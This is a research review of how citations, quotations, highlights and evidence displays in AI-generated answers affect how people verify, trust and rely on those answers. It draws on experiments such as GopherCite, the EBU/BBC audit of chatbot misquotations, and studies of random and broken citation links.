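| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
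| Wrong answers rejected | 55% | 72% |

Students who saw highlights accepted more answers, both right and wrong. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. Scores varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, the increase for wrong answers is probably real, but the smaller increase for correct answers could easily be due to chance.

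Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. On their figures, this would be true if the model were right more than about 75% of the time. But students could also get high overall accuracy by accepting every answer. If the model were right 90% of the time, accepting every answer would score 90%, while students with highlights would judge about 82% of answers correctly.

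The two experiments may disagree because they involved different kinds of error. In the medical study, the summary contradicted the note or added something to it, and the link could take the reader straight to the relevant passage. For instance, one summary mentioned tests to monitor blood pressure, while the linked line in the note described the condition as stable. In the other experiment, an answer could use the right facts but reason incorrectly from them, and matching colours would make it look well grounded without revealing the faulty step.

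The tasks also differed. The medical questions required people to find out what the note said, while the students could simply accept or reject an answer. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of error using the same display.

Links can also be wrong. Medical specialists reviewed 159 links from the summary system and found that 129 were completely correct, 18 differed slightly in meaning from the source, and 12 were wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make readers think an unsupported claim has evidence. A convenient highlight could also discourage people from reading the rest of the document, which might contain an important qualification.

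Studies of related tools suggest that showing readers the evidence is safer than telling them whether a claim is right. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers with a full document, a few passages retrieved from it, or another model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People checked answers faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as well. The explanations were also quick to use, but people relied on them too much and made more mistakes.

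*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found something similar when people judged factual claims that an AI system was unsure about. Showing them only the evidence and search results raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on claims the system had judged correctly, and did not lower it on claims the system had misjudged. Other forms of help, which did more of the judging for people, led them to rely on the system too much when it was wrong. Colouring a claim red or green carries a similar risk because it gives readers a verdict, whereas highlighting the source passage lets them judge the claim themselves.

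The passage also has to be short enough to use. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked answers against source text selected by a tool called BLIP. They thought BLIP showed the right amount of text 82% of the time, far more often than ordinary retrieval did. Long selections were still hard to interpret even when they contained nothing unnecessary, and the study identified highlighting keywords within them as one improvement.

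## Does quoting the source word for word make claims easier to verify?

Quoting seems to make individual claims faster to check. In the main experiment on this question, people took over 40% longer to check a sentence when a model had reworded its source instead of quoting it. But the researchers paid those people to check and told them that every quotation was exact. Most readers aren't paid to check and have no assurance that quotations are exact, and chatbots do misquote.

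### What software can check

Software can check a quotation without understanding it, by searching the cited page for the same string of characters. Suppose a model cites Cool Cosmos and puts "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,628 km)" in quotation marks. The search fails because the page has 5,268 km, so the software can flag or remove the quotation. If the model had made the same mistake in its own words, there would be no full quotation to search for, and checking the claim would usually require a second model to compare meanings.

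A successful match shows that the words exist in the source, but the reader still has to judge their context and relevance.

Automated checks of quotations often allow small differences from the source, because an exact search would reject many genuine quotations over a line break or a misread letter in a scan. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a research tool for searching documents from the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries. The tool runs on Anthropic's Claude, but a simple script with no language model compares each quotation with the scanned text, allowing for scanning errors. If a scan is hard to read, the tool warns the user to look at the original.

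The storytelling assistant that Xu and colleagues tested also allows partial matches. It scores an exact match at 1.0, a quotation that shares many words with the source between 0.4 and 1.0, and one that shares only scattered keywords below 0.4. It adds a green underline to quotations that score 0.8 or higher.

This tolerance can let serious errors through. Eight of the nine words in the misquoted Ganymede sentence match the source. If the score were the share of matching words, it would be 0.89, and the wrong diameter would get a green underline. Requiring an exact match for numbers and for words such as "not" would prevent this.

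### GopherCite, an early system trained to quote

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, one of the first language models trained to back its answers with exact quotations. It passed the user's question to Google Search, read long stretches of the resulting pages, then wrote a claim, a page title and a quotation in a fixed format. Constrained decoding, which FullCite also used, limited the quotation to the page's exact words. Without it, the largest model quoted sources exactly about 75% of the time after a short period of training.

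Forcing a model to quote exactly doesn't make it choose a useful quotation. Menick and colleagues also imposed this requirement on a model that had seen only a few examples in its prompt. On questions that asked for an explanation, human raters judged 20.7% of its answers to be both plausible and supported by the quotation.

Much of GopherCite's training therefore focused on choosing good answers and evidence. Raters compared pairs of answers and marked whether each was plausible and supported, and a second model learned to predict their judgements. GopherCite then wrote up to 64 candidate answers and showed the one with the highest predicted score. Its best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 67% of the explanation questions and 80% of a set of short factual questions. Answers and evidence selected by people met the same standard on 83.5% of the factual questions.

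The second model was given the quotation but not the rest of the page, to match what users would see. Training therefore favoured quotations that looked convincing on their own, even if the next sentence on the page retracted the claim.

GopherCite also wrote each claim before its quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the model had relied on the page it quoted.

### Five kinds of answer

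Worledge and colleagues studied what readers gain and lose as an answer departs from its source's wording. They defined five kinds of answer by the logical relation between a sentence and the quotes it is based on. A sentence is equivalent to a quote if both convey the same information. A quote entails a sentence if the sentence adds no information to the quote, though it may leave things out or draw a conclusion from it.

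The examples in this table use the Cool Cosmos statement that Ganymede "has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)".

| Kind of answer | Relation to the source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | The answer is a list of source passages | A paragraph from Cool Cosmos |
| Quoted | Equivalent, in the source's words | Ganymede "has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)" |
| Paraphrased | Equivalent, in new words | Ganymede is 3,270 miles, or 5,268 km, across |
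| Entailed | The source entails the whole sentence | Ganymede is more than 5,000 km across |
| Abstractive | The sentence may add claims without a source | Ganymede is 5,268 km across, and Galileo discovered it in 1610 |

Worledge and colleagues produced the last four kinds of answer with GPT-4. They had it write a quoted answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote that version as a paraphrased, an entailed and an abstractive answer. The extractive answer consisted of the longer passages that contained the quotes. Because all five started from the same evidence, they differ mainly in how they are written.

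The experiment also included two other systems. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and Google's Vertex tool then added citations. The other was Google's Gemini chatbot as it worked in August and September 2024.

Thirty-one annotators evaluated the seven systems on 480 questions. Some were real Google searches, and others asked for an answer to such a search that a third-grader would understand. The rest were about health or required facts from several sources.

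### How long each kind takes to check

For each sentence, annotators saw the source passages alongside, with the cited words highlighted, and decided whether the sources supported everything in the sentence. To allow for differences in reading speed, Worledge and colleagues compared each annotator with themselves:

Relative time to verify = time for a sentence ÷ the same annotator's average time for sentences in quoted answers

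Paraphrasing the source instead of quoting it raised verification time by over 40%, even though a paraphrase is supposed to contain the same information. This is the strongest evidence for quotation, because little changed except the wording. Readers probably spent the extra time deciding whether the paraphrase and the source meant the same thing. Sentences with post-hoc citations took up to three times as long to verify as quoted ones.

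The last column of this table comes from the researchers' counts of sentences that lacked full support.

| Kind of answer | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4 with post-hoc citations | 34 | 3.14 | 43% |

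The post-hoc system was slow to check partly because each cited sentence had about three citations to read. Bad citations also took longer to judge, but even among fully supported sentences, checking took longer as answers moved further from their sources.

Quotation saves readers less time than the timings for single sentences suggest, because quoted answers contain more sentences to check. The quoted answers had 1,381 sentences in total, and the entailed answers had 776. When Worledge and colleagues compared whole answers, the entailed and abstractive ones took about as long to check as the quoted ones, or longer.

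The times also leave out opening a source and finding the passage, because the passage was already on the screen. Annotators were told to trust that every quotation was word for word. A reader without that assurance also has to compare the quotation with the source, which could use up much of the time saved. A product would therefore need to check its quotations and tell readers it had done so.

Annotators rated answers as more useful the further the answers moved from the source. They rated GPT-4's answers from memory as much as 200% more useful than the extractive answers, but the share of fully supported sentences was over 50% lower. The 200% figure is hard to interpret because annotators used a scale from 1 to 3, on which the average could rise that much only by going from the lowest possible score to the highest. The researchers may have rescaled the ratings. The ratings also measured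 only how useful an answer seemed, since annotators often couldn't know whether it was correct.

Gemini's results are now history. Sources fully supported only 15.0% of its sentences, mostly because the rest had no citation at all.

### When quotes give the facts but not the answer

One question in the experiment asked whether the directors of the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations that named the directors, Enrique Dawi and Reg Traviss, and described Dawi as Argentine and Traviss as British. These facts were enough to answer the question, but the quoted answer did not include the word "no" because no source had compared the two men.

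The entailed answer began with "No" and gave the two nationalities in a single sentence. But it cited only three of the four quotes, leaving out the one that called Dawi Argentine. One of the three described his film as Argentine, but not the director himself. A reader could easily miss this, because the sentence is correct and has three citations after it.

Worledge and colleagues reviewed 40 quoted answers to questions that needed several sources, all with low usefulness ratings. Of these, 52.5% gave the facts without the conclusion. Paraphrasing didn't make answers to these questions more useful, since a faithful paraphrase can't add a conclusion either.

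Quotation also keeps the source's style and level of detail, which may not suit the question. One quoted answer, meant to explain the Episcopal Church's hierarchy to a third-grader, included the words "bicameral" and "synodical". Of the low-rated answers to questions of this kind, 71.8% had an unsuitable style. Among low-rated answers to health questions, 80% were too long. One person asked how often to check their blood sugar and got nine quotations, including instructions for using a test strip.

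Worledge and colleagues suggest quoting the most important information and writing the rest freely, as journalists do. For the film question, an answer could consist of "no" and a quotation of a few words about each director. The reader would then need to check two quotations and make one easy inference.

### Whether people check more

The annotators earned $16 an hour and had to judge each sentence before moving on. The experiment therefore shows that people who are already checking claims can do so faster with quotations, but not that quotations lead more people to check. Worledge and colleagues also did not test whether citations help people notice a model's mistakes.

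Faster checking might encourage people to check more often. But readers could also take the quotation marks as proof and not open the source. In He and Liu's experiments, people clicked less when they had hover cards, perhaps because they felt they had already seen enough.

The storytelling experiment by Xu and colleagues can't show whether quotation makes claims easier to verify, because both versions of its assistant quoted sources. Participants hovered much more often with the coloured underlines, but perceived ease didn't increase significantly. Of the 26 participants, 17 opened at least one source with the underlines, compared with 11 without them.

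Source visits shorter than 30 seconds rose from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. People may have gone straight to a quotation, read the lines around it and returned to their work. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers made 16 comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Longer visits and total reading time also rose, but not significantly.

Quotations also take up space. One participant described them as "a big wall of text", and four said that lack of time limited how much they checked.

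A good match may also lead some people to trust an answer too much. One participant trusted answers more after seeing a score of 100%, which means only that the words appear in the document. Another thought some of the assistant's answers about hydrogen were misleading and factually wrong.

### Altered and invented quotations

Many chatbots have shown quotations that don't match their sources. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot.

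These rates count answers, and one answer can contain several quotations, so the share of individual quotations with errors is probably lower. An earlier BBC study counted quotations instead. It found that 13% of those the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article, according to Nieman Lab, a news site about journalism. The two studies measure different things, so their similar percentages don't show that accuracy stayed the same.

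Some of the errors changed the meaning. Perplexity quoted a statement as saying that Türkiye had left the EU's membership criteria "unmet", when the original said they were "not up for negotiation". In an answer about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, it altered one quotation from a union leader and apparently invented two others.

Searching the source for the quoted words would catch these errors, but not a quotation attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT attributed the words "balanced and fair" to Volodymyr Zelensky when the cited article correctly attributed them to a Ukrainian minister. A search would find the words in the article and miss the error.

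In another answer, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. If an article put only "stupid" in quotation marks, quotation-checking software that ignored punctuation would find "stupid trade war" in the text and accept the false quotation.

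The journalists tested free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, and newer models may quote more accurately. But in autumn 2025, Xu and colleagues told OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b to quote exactly, and at least 5.9% of its quotations were still faulty.

Automatic checks still seem useful with newer models. In preliminary tests, Akselrad and Proctor, who developed INDRA, gave the same documents to INDRA and to Claude Sonnet 5 without INDRA's safeguards. INDRA produced significantly fewer fabrications and misuses of sources. This result reflects all of INDRA's safeguards together, not just the quotation check.

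### Exact words, wrong meaning

An exact quotation can still mislead if it loses its context. Worledge and colleagues found that only 3 of 1,383 quotations failed to support any claim in the answer, all because the answer had taken them out of context. However, annotators saw passages of about 1,000 characters, not whole pages, so they could have missed a qualification elsewhere on the page.

In one case, someone asked about the right to property under India's constitution. The answer quoted a page as stating that it is a "legal right but not a Fundamental Right". On the page, this was a statement for students to judge in a multiple-choice question. It happens to be true, but the page would have listed the false options in the same form.

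Pronouns cause a similar problem. The training guide for annotators included an answer about lithium batteries that quoted Wikipedia: "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production". The article was referring to products such as glass, grease and batteries, but the answer put the quotation after a sentence about separating lithium metal with electricity, so "these uses" seemed to mean that process. Another answer, to a question about who played a character's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, quoted a sentence that began with the actress's dates on the show and called her only "she".

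Jokes and fiction can also mislead when quoted accurately. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers to these questions plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

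Requiring a model to quote its source can push it towards a false answer. Few people write that Red Bull doesn't give anyone wings, so a model has much more text to quote for the false claim that it does. Other true claims are too broad for a short quotation to support. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to quote the occupations of every president.

Some documents mislead on purpose, and a string check can confirm that a quotation from one is exact without showing that it is true. INDRA's archives include tobacco industry training material that taught that "the question of smoking and health is still a question". The check would confirm those words whether an answer used them as good evidence of what the industry told its representatives or as bad evidence about smoking.

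A model can also quote accurately and in context but present only one side of the evidence. A quotation from a single study may look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several later studies failed to reproduce its result. Menick and colleagues propose having a second model search for quotations against the claim, though they didn't test this. Akselrad and Proctor instead instruct INDRA's model to report which documents contain no evidence for a claim. The report covers only the documents the user selected, so it can't reveal a contrary study outside that set.

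## Do citations raise trust even when they are wrong?

Citations slightly raise trust in AI answers. In the largest experiment on the question, they raised it about as much when the links were broken or irrelevant. Most people didn't open the links, so few could have noticed. People can also trust an answer more without relying on it more. In another experiment, people given links to good sources accepted fewer wrong answers, even though they rated those answers as better justified.

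A citation can be wrong because it leads to a missing or unrelated page. A sound citation can also accompany a wrong answer, and the reader can then use it to find the mistake. The main experiments on trust tested wrong citations, while the best evidence on reliance comes from sound citations next to wrong answers.

### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and software cut them to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five per answer. The citations were post-hoc, meaning the software found them by searching Google for pages related to the finished answer.

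Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got random ones from earlier participants' questions. Someone who asked about Ganymede might get the address of a page about mortgages. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see its web address only by hovering over it.

People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between one citation and five was not. Ding and colleagues suggest that a single citation may be enough to reassure people.

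A regression that adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics put the gain from relevant citations at 0.394 points. Random citations scored 0.268 lower than relevant ones, which leaves a small gain over no citations at all:

Gain from random citations = 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

Ding and colleagues write that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their evidence is weak. They didn't directly test the 0.126 gain in trust, which has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, based on the group sizes. The true margin is probably wider because they treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. Their only direct comparison was between answers without citations, which averaged 7.73, and answers whose random citations people had checked, which averaged 7.55. The difference was not significant.

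The lower trust in random citations is also hard to explain. A random citation looked like a relevant one until someone hovered over it to see its address, and people did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%). To produce the whole gap of 0.268, the checked answers would have had to lose almost three points each. But checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers, so most of the gap must come from answers whose citations nobody checked. The gap may reflect a difference between the people in the two groups.

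### What checking meant

Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation as checking it. Hovering showed the reader a web address, which can reveal that a source is off-topic or from a familiar publisher but can't confirm a claim. Some hovers were probably accidental. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people hovered at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. Five citations give readers more reason to look, but they also make it more likely that a pointer will cross one by accident.

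People gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's work, which suggests that trusting someone means monitoring them less. On this theory, doubt leads people to check an answer.

Checking could also create doubt, especially if the address has nothing to do with the question. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because people gave their rating only after any hovering. Any doubt that checking created seems not to have lasted, since people's trust in the next few answers didn't fall significantly after they hovered over a random citation. But few people did this, so the analysis could have missed a modest drop.

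Ding and colleagues found that citations increased trust, but their experiment also didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake.

### Broken and irrelevant links in search answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 participants to represent US adults. Each read answers from Google's AI search feature to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text was the same for every group, but one group saw it without links and another saw it with clickable references.

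After each answer, people rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral averaged these five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. They also asked whether people would share the answer with an interested friend.

References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. Both effects were statistically significant but small. Trust scores typically varied by about 1.2 points, so the gain in trust was less than a tenth of that. When Li and Aral analysed the nine searches separately, references significantly increased trust and willingness to share in only three.

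To test bad references, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers. The replacement was broken in five of the searches and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person saw some answers with a bad link and others with only good ones, so Li and Aral could compare the same person's ratings of both kinds.

| Type of bad link | Change in trust compared with good links | Approximate 95% range |
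|---|---|---|
| Broken or irrelevant | −0.021 | −0.05 to +0.01 |
| Broken only | −0.021 | −0.05 to +0.01 |
| Irrelevant only | −0.009 | −0.14 to +0.12 |

None of these changes was significant. Li and Aral conclude that references create a "veneer of rigor" that increases trust whether or not the links are valid. The result for broken links supports this fairly well, although broken links could have removed about half of the 0.091 gain. The estimate for irrelevant links is too imprecise to rule out that they cancelled the gain.

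Few people had a chance to notice the bad links. With references, people made only about one extra click for every three answers and spent about six more seconds on each, and only one link in each altered answer was bad. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people react when they discover a bad link.

Two of Google's original answers contained mistakes. The answer about fighting inflation recommended some measures that governments use against deflation, such as higher spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about deflation. References still significantly raised trust in this answer, as they did on two other subjects, even though the cited article's title could have alerted readers to the mistake. The vaccine answer gave too narrow an age range for a booster, and references had no significant effect on trust there. Two answers are too few to establish a pattern,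 but the inflation result shows that a citation can make a flawed answer more convincing.

### Colour and warnings

A third group in Li and Aral's experiment saw answers with coloured text and no references. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant, so the colours showed how well each statement matched other sources. Li and Aral instead describe the colours as showing the AI's confidence, and conclude that they lower trust whether that confidence is high or low.

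Each coloured answer had either both green and orange or only orange warnings. Overall, trust in these answers was 0.157 lower than in plain text, and answers with only orange scored 0.338 lower than those with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, trust in the two-colour answers was about the same as in plain text (−0.157 + 0.338 ÷ 2 = +0.012). The answers with only orange would then account for nearly all of the drop.

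Readers' lower trust in the answers with orange highlighting may have been sensible, because the researchers used orange to mark claims that conflicted with evidence online.

### Why the two studies disagree about bad links

Ding and colleagues found that bad citations reduced trust, while Li and Aral found almost no effect. Their bad citations were quite different.

| | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral |
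|---|---|---|
| What was bad | Every citation the person saw | One link in some answers |
| How to notice | Hover over a number | Usually, open the link |
| Who gave the ratings being compared | Different people | The same people |
| Effect on trust | −0.268 on a 10-point scale | −0.021 on a 7-point scale |

This may be because a random address looks off-topic, while a broken link can have a plausible address. Someone who asks about Ganymede and sees a page about mortgages will know at once that something is wrong, but an invented address on NASA's website would look fine until it failed to load.

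This probably explains how some individuals reacted, but it can't explain much of the difference between the averages, because participants in the first study didn't hover over any citation in more than 90% of the cited answers. Li and Aral's comparison is also more reliable because it uses the same people's ratings of good and bad links. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, since most people in both couldn't tell whether a citation was good without having looked at it.

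Both experiments ran in March and early April 2024, when Google's AI answers were still experimental. People who have since come across many bad links may have become more suspicious of citations or stopped noticing them.

### Good sources next to wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether sources changed the answers people gave. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. One question was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then looked at the sources, found the error and corrected it.

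In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. This table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
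|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed more with Theta's wrong answers than with its right ones when the answers came without explanations or sources. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so people relied on Theta more appropriately.

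Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the second and fourth rows are the closest to ordinary use. In those rows, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 1.7 percentage points and cut agreement with wrong ones by 5.9 points. This is a useful improvement, but people still agreed with more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

Showing sources without an explanation worked best when Theta was wrong. But if people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, showing both would produce more correct answers than sources alone once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90% accuracy, people would get about 74% of questions right with both and 69% with sources alone.

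The links were useful partly because people could use them to find the correct answer. All of the sources were real and relevant, and most were accurate, so a source next to a wrong answer often contradicted it. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. But 189 of the 308 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and didn't open them. Part of this gap may come from other differences between people who choose to open sources and those who don't.

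Even those who clicked got most of these questions wrong. Some may have missed the relevant passage because each link led to a whole page, and others may have trusted Theta over the page.

Kim and colleagues also found that sources made wrong answers look better. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 47.1%. But adding sources also lowered agreement with these wrong answers by ten points. Whether sources appeared to mislead people or help them therefore depended on whether one looked at their ratings or their final answers.

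This may be why the results on trust look worse than those on reliance. Trust ratings reflect the impression that sources make on everyone, including people who don't open them. The fall in agreement is probably due in large part to the minority who open them.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent). For example, one of Theta's answers put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three questions had such contradictions, which the researchers didn't assign at random, so those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

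Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links would presumably not help, and could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Their experiment also didn't include sources that repeat the answer's mistake. If Cool Cosmos gave the same wrong diameter for Ganymede as the answer did, a reader who opened the page would become more confident in the wrong figure.

### First impressions of sources

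Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person looked for at least 30 seconds at one screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator of reliability. Others had source icons, a confidence label or percentage, or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed.

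People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and incorrect ones at 3.63. Some errors were serious, such as the wrong answer about the drug, which allowed up to 7,400 mg a day when the correct maximum was 2,400 mg.

The type of indicator made little difference. Answers with source icons alone received the highest accuracy rating, 3.79, but no two types differed significantly once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. On trust, source icons scored significantly higher than confidence percentages, though the difference was small. After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust.

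Answers marked as high-confidence were rated 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, almost the same gap as between correct and incorrect answers. The effect of these labels didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers, so an unwarranted label could mislead people about as much as a warranted one would help them.

The experiment has limited bearing on citations because participants saw screenshots and could not open the sources. It measured only the effect of seeing source icons, which seems to be very small. Warren and colleagues suggest that participants may also have paid less attention because they had no decision to make.

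### Is the extra trust warranted?

Ding and colleagues argue that being able to check an answer makes it more trustworthy. On this view, citations deserve some trust even from readers who don't use them. People treat references in an encyclopedia this way. Few readers follow them, but an author who knows that somebody might has a reason to be careful.

That argument is weaker for AI answers. Thousands of people read the same encyclopedia article, so one careful reader can correct it for everyone else. A chatbot often writes an answer for just one person, so nobody else will check it.

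The other view is that citations take the place of checking. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check them. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a link made it seem as though the AI "actually went in and did research". *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* attributes this partly to product design, concluding that many chatbots reduce references to "static decorations" when they could help people verify answers.

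Whether an unopened citation should increase trust depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

Odds that a cited answer is right = odds before seeing the citation × (share of right answers with citations ÷ share of wrong answers with citations)

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If it attaches citations to 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and a citation should not change anyone's trust. If it still cites sources for 95% of its right answers but only half of its wrong ones, the odds that a cited answer is right rise to 7.6 to 1, or about 88%.

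On current evidence, some products seem closer to the first case. In the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, Google's overviews with citations scored no better on physicians' criteria than those without. A citation the reader hasn't opened is a better sign that a claim has some support, at least for popular searches, where the cited pages backed about 89% of claims. Readers can therefore reasonably take a citation as a sign that a claim can be checked, but not as evidence that anyone has checked it or that it is true.

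Citations would tell readers more if systems also labelled answers that had no source. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. They then showed the same pairs with truthful notes about each answer's quality. Depending on the test, the better answer came with its source passages, with links from each statement to a source, or with a note that it covered several aspects of the subject. Some of the weaker answers, which the model had written from memory, carried a notice that they had "no traceable origin".

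People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them. They switched from the worse answer to the better one most often when individual statements had links, in 27 of 100 comparisons. Sources made less difference on questions of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

The study had only 21 participants, and six of them supplied 60% of the judgements. The notes also came close to telling people which answer to choose. Even so, the result suggests that people will respond to an honest display without checking the sources. In a real product, it would be difficult to identify which answers need the warning.

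In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with citations that showed how the chatbot had reached a figure. Their chatbot analysed records of visits to a shopping website. When a user hovered over a figure such as "31.30%", a panel showed which visitors the chatbot had counted and what it had calculated.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 90 people, using a chatbot whose citations linked to calculations rather than web pages. In the first, all of the chatbot's claims were correct, and people rated them as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people rated those as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the underlying computer code. Hovering over a citation showed the evidence itself, whereas in the experiment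 by Ding and colleagues it showed only an address.

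## Do more detailed evidence displays lead to better judgements?

Some interfaces split a sentence into claims and show the evidence for each. These displays can help people who have already set out to examine a claim. In one study, 15 health and graduate students rewrote claims more accurately with such a display than with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. But, as mentioned earlier, the researchers who used PaperTrail trusted the model less but kept just as much of its text. Neither study reports whether people accepted true claims and rejected false ones.

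### How attribution gradients work

Kambhamettu and colleagues added attribution gradients to OpenSciLM, a system that answers scientific questions from open-access papers. The reader unfolds a citation in steps:

1. Clicking a cited sentence splits it into separate claims.
2. Choosing a claim brings up stacked bars that count the excerpts for and against it.
3. Clicking a bar lists the excerpts.
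4. A "show source" button opens the paper at the highlighted excerpt, next to a generated note on how it relates to the claim.
5. If the excerpt cites another paper for its evidence, the reader can unfold that citation too and see excerpts from the second paper.

The bars separate a paper's own evidence from evidence it cites. In one example, a paper only mentioned earlier research on brainstorming with AI. Unfolding the citation gave a more precise account of how one of those studies found that AI made people's ideas less diverse.

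The excerpts come from every source the answer cites, because sources cited elsewhere in the answer often contained important evidence about the claim. The bars count excerpts, not studies, so a paper that repeats its main result in the abstract, results and conclusion could add three to the total. The display also can't include evidence from papers the answer didn't cite, so a one-sided choice of sources skews the bars.

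### What readers did with them

Each student examined one claim with attribution gradients and another with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about papers and links to passages in them. One claim was about how recommendation algorithms affect people's preferences, and the other was about ChatGPT's effect on the diversity of ideas. The students had ten minutes per claim and were told to review the evidence as if preparing to explain it to a colleague. They then rewrote the claim without looking at the sources, and a doctoral student who didn't know which interface they had used graded the rewritten version.

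| Average grade for the rewritten claim | ChatDOC | Attribution gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.87 | 4.00 |
| Correctness | 3.07 | 4.13 |
| Faithfulness to the evidence | 2.87 | 4.00 |
| How specifically it described the effect | 2.60 | 3.93 |
| How specific its evidence was | 2.40 | 3.80 |
| Amount of evidence | 2.60 | 3.33 |

Every difference except the last was statistically significant. The improvements were large, and ChatDOC was a serious alternative because it had all the same papers loaded. But the results come from two claims and one grader, and the study can't show which parts of the design helped.

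The students also answered a multiple-choice question about how well the evidence justified the claim. This was the most direct test of their judgement, but Kambhamettu and colleagues don't report the results.

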